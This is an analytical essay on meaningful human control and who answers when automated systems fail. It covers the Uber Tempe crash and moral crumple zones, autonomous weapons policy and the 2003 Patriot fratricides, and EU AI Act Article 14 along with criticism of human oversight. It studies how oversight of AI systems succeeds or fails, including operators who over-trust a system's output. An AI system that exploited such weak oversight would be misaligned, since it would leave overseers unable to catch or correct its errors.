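For a driverless car, the reasons that matter most belong to the public, which makes the traffic rules. A passenger who is late for work might want the car to pass a stopped school bus. If the car stops anyway, it is still under human control, because it tracks the legislators' reason for the rule, which is to protect children. The car also has to stop for the right reason, since one that stops only because the vehicle ahead has stopped will not stop for the bus when it is first in the queue.

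*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes several levels of reasons, from moral ones such as obeying the law to operational ones such as steering. A system can satisfy one level and fail another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may follow a person's immediate intentions perfectly while failing their longer-term ones. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin is an example. It followed the remote agent's "No", but the agent's job was to help it drive lawfully and safely.

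Tracing can fail even when nobody is careless in their own work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both knows the limits and accepts responsibility. Something similar happened at Uber before the crash in Tempe. The engineers knew that the car would not always brake hard for a hazard and relied on the safety driver to do it, while the safety driver behaved as if the car could handle hazards on its own.

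This account supports control by design, since a city could improve tracking by giving driverless cars separate lanes so that they never have to interpret a cyclist's movements. But it also requires a company to train its staff and make sure that particular people know what they are responsible for, which a purely technical solution might miss. A manager who signs a safety case also has to understand its argument.

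The conditions are hard to apply, however, because people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that designers still lacked general properties they could build and check, and proposed some. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' behaviour with how much control they feel they have over partially automated cars. That feeling is worth measuring, but complacent drivers may feel more in control than they are. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is guilty.

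### Moral crumple zones and the Tempe prosecution

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way and so protect the reputation of the technology. A *moral crumple zone* forms when people hold an operator responsible for a failure that the operator had only limited control over.

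Elish finds the pattern in the news coverage of Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing instruments and alarms. She objects that the rules left responsibility with the person after much of the control had moved to the machine, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it disconnects as its certification allows and gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

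Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display led technicians to think it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction. An operator is more likely to be blamed after a sudden, widely reported accident in which they seem to have had a chance to act.

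The safety driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, was in that position. Within days of Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. A year after the crash, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back.

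Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber's staff on her work phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, so in their view a fatal crash was bound to happen eventually.

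Vasquez does not fit Elish's definition perfectly, because she had some real control, and it is reasonable to hold someone responsible for not doing a job they had agreed to do. But the NTSB had blamed Uber's safety management as well as her inattention, and Vasquez, who had the least influence over that management, was the only person convicted of a crime.

That outcome is also a poor deterrent. Punishing Vasquez may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it will not stop their attention from fading during hours of uneventful watching. Uber's managers could have guarded against that, for example by keeping the second crew member.

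The Uber case shows the risk in the third claim. If the person who can intervene must also be the person who answers for the outcome, a company can shield itself from blame by hiring an operator. Without an operator to blame, the question of what Uber's managers had done would have been much harder to avoid.

### Weapons and the decision to kill

Weapons are the hardest case because killing may be their intended function. Many people believe a human being must make the decision, even if the system would produce the correct result without one.

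#### The US directive

The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days (by early September) and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

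The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 text has several means of securing this:

- Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions.
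- The weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and do not target people.

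The second requirement resembles a driverless car's fallback. Responsibility also extends beyond the operator. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The wording leaves open how much judgement is "appropriate". Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to UN talks on why the policy does not simply require control. The delegation said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike controls the weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment".

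#### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

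A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path matched very broad criteria. The Tornado also didn't answer a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and the board thought its identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had little information from elsewhere because the battery didn't have its full communications equipment.

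A person did decide to fire. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot's performance. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but the batteries in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles over about 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in that time, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very reliable classifier is dangerous. If it led to the destruction of one friendly aircraft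 in every 20,000 missions, about two would be lost over 41,000 missions. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible.

The Tornado's destruction is strong evidence that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. The Patriot crew had the authority not to fire, but little reason to doubt the system's classification. Both inquiries nevertheless support improving human judgement as well as design. Narrower classification criteria would have helped, and so would training the crew to ask whether a lone "missile" made sense.

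#### Arguments for a human decision

One practical argument for a mandatory human decision is based on the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A programmer cannot make the second judgement months in advance, because it depends on what the attack is for and who is nearby. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, therefore wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

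Another objection to autonomous weapons would apply even if they never made a mistake, so test results can't answer it. Its supporters argue that a machine cannot appreciate what it means to take a life, so letting it choose whom to kill denies the victim's dignity. But they also have to explain why a soldier treats a victim with more dignity when he approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, or fires artillery at people he will never see.

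The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. This is easier to defend than a single rule for every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, and using it is unlikely to involve a difficult moral choice. A drone searching for fighters in a town may have more time, but using it constantly involves such choices.

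#### Arguments for judgement through design

Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, argues that the procedures armed forces already use to plan attacks can give people enough control. A commander decides where and when to use a weapon, against what, and with what precautions. Nobody needs to approve the final step if the commander releases the weapon only where it can behave as intended, and the commander is responsible if it is used elsewhere. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a related idea, in which a commander sets directives in advance for what an autonomous system may do.

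Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control at a distance, but doubt that present procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would need to know how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A rule can make a commander responsible without providing this knowledge.

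The argument from design also depends on how long the weapon operates. A commander can reasonably foresee what a missile-defence gun will meet in the next ten minutes on an empty sea, but not what a drone will meet while searching a city for two days. Tight limits on time, area and type of target therefore provide much of the control that supporters of a final human decision want from a person, and they do not depend on an operator's attention. But for attacks on people, a human decision shortly before the attack has a clear advantage, because the operator can notice a child who was not there during planning. The operator needs enough time and information to refuse, and should not be penalised for refusing.

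#### The UN talks and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and three opposed it. An expert group in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, with a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts have combined a ban on some weapons with limits on others and referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding rule.

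American policy may be moving towards less direct human control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document says that humans currently initiate actions but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

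Earlier that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should set the limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February, the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

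Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that weapons that decide to kill without human involvement might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and the necessary safeguards did not exist. His argument was about design assurance, not that a machine must never decide to kill. The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. An elected government has a better claim than a company to set military policy. But a manufacturer that believes its product is unfit for a particular use has good reason not to supply it for that use, particularly if it would later have to answer for the consequences.

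Congress could settle some of this by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

### Who answers for a car

Road law has to distinguish automated driving from driver assistance. A person using driver assistance is still the driver and must watch the road, however well the car steers. When driving is automated, the person is legally allowed to stop watching, so it would be unfair to punish them for what the car then does.

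The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this reasoning. Once the relevant provisions are in force, a user-in-charge will not be criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities will pursue the company responsible for the feature. They can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and giving false safety information can be a crime.

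Even while protected, the user must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts. If the user ignores a transition demand until the time for responding runs out, the protection ends and the law treats them as the driver from then on.

A separate British law from 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

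German law reaches a similar result through an older rule. A vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, is liable for the harm it causes even without fault, and insurance covers this. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. A person who switches on a Level 3 system still counts as the driver, but they have a good defence if they used the system properly and it made no transition demand. The car records whether the person or the system was in control, which helps to show whether the driver was at fault. For automated driving, Germany doubles the usual limits on the keeper's no-fault liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

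In both countries, then, a victim can receive compensation without anyone first identifying a person who could have intervened. Both countries can still punish someone who ignored a duty.

The United States has no comparable national scheme, so courts divide responsibility case by case. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned him 67 per cent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict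 in February 2026.

In the same year as the Key Largo crash, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in what LAist describes as probably the first felony case of its kind. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

If nobody is driving a car, attention turns to the company that operates it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report rather than the driving.

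| Case | Who could intervene | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe | The safety driver | The safety driver, by criminal conviction |
| Tesla on Autopilot, Key Largo | The driver | The driver and Tesla, in a civil case |
| Driverless Cruise car, San Francisco | Nobody in the car | Cruise, for misleading investigators |
| Authorised self-driving feature, UK | The user, after a transition demand | The company for the driving; the insurer pays victims first |

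Police have had trouble penalising minor offences by driverless cars. In 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026 California's police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation, which also goes to the state's motor vehicle department. A notice costs the company less than a fine, but the department can use repeated notices as grounds to restrict the company's permit.

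These examples favour making the company answerable whenever its system is driving. The company chose the software, sees the data from every car and can correct a fault across the fleet. Drivers who use assistance systems should remain responsible for watching the road, but the Key Largo verdict was right that the manufacturer can be responsible too, because a company that sells a system knowing that people will trust it too much contributes to the crashes that result.

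### Article 14 and the criticism of human oversight

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act turns human oversight into a general legal requirement. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or that authorities use to assess benefit claims. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing them must be able to:

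- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware that they may trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

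These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 14 does not apply directly to either of the main cases. The Act excludes military systems and leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Applying Article 14 literally to driverless cars would make little sense if it meant a person had to be able to override every manoeuvre.

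In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they do badly. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can say that a human makes the final decision, which reassures the public and shifts blame from the people who bought the software to the clerk who used it.

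This is the moral crumple zone again, but Green adds that requiring human oversight can get the faulty system approved in the first place. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any proposed oversight works, and let the public review both before they proceed.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green has shown only that untested oversight is weak. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate information about the system and its situation, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. An organisation can provide much of this by giving staff more time per case, showing them the evidence behind a recommendation and protecting them from managers who punish disagreement.

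An agency can also measure how well its officers catch errors. Suppose it plants 200 wrong recommendations among their ordinary cases, and they catch 40, or one in five. If doubling the time for each case raises this to 150, the agency has learned that its staff can oversee the system but need twice as long to do it properly. An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 200, so the agency should also count how often officers overrule correct ones.

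The reply is partly persuasive, but accepting it means accepting much of Green's argument. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26 requires users to choose suitable people for it, but neither sets a minimum success rate. Until an agency has measured how often its oversight succeeds, it should have to justify the system as if nobody were checking it, and the system should not be approved if it would be unacceptable without a human reviewer.
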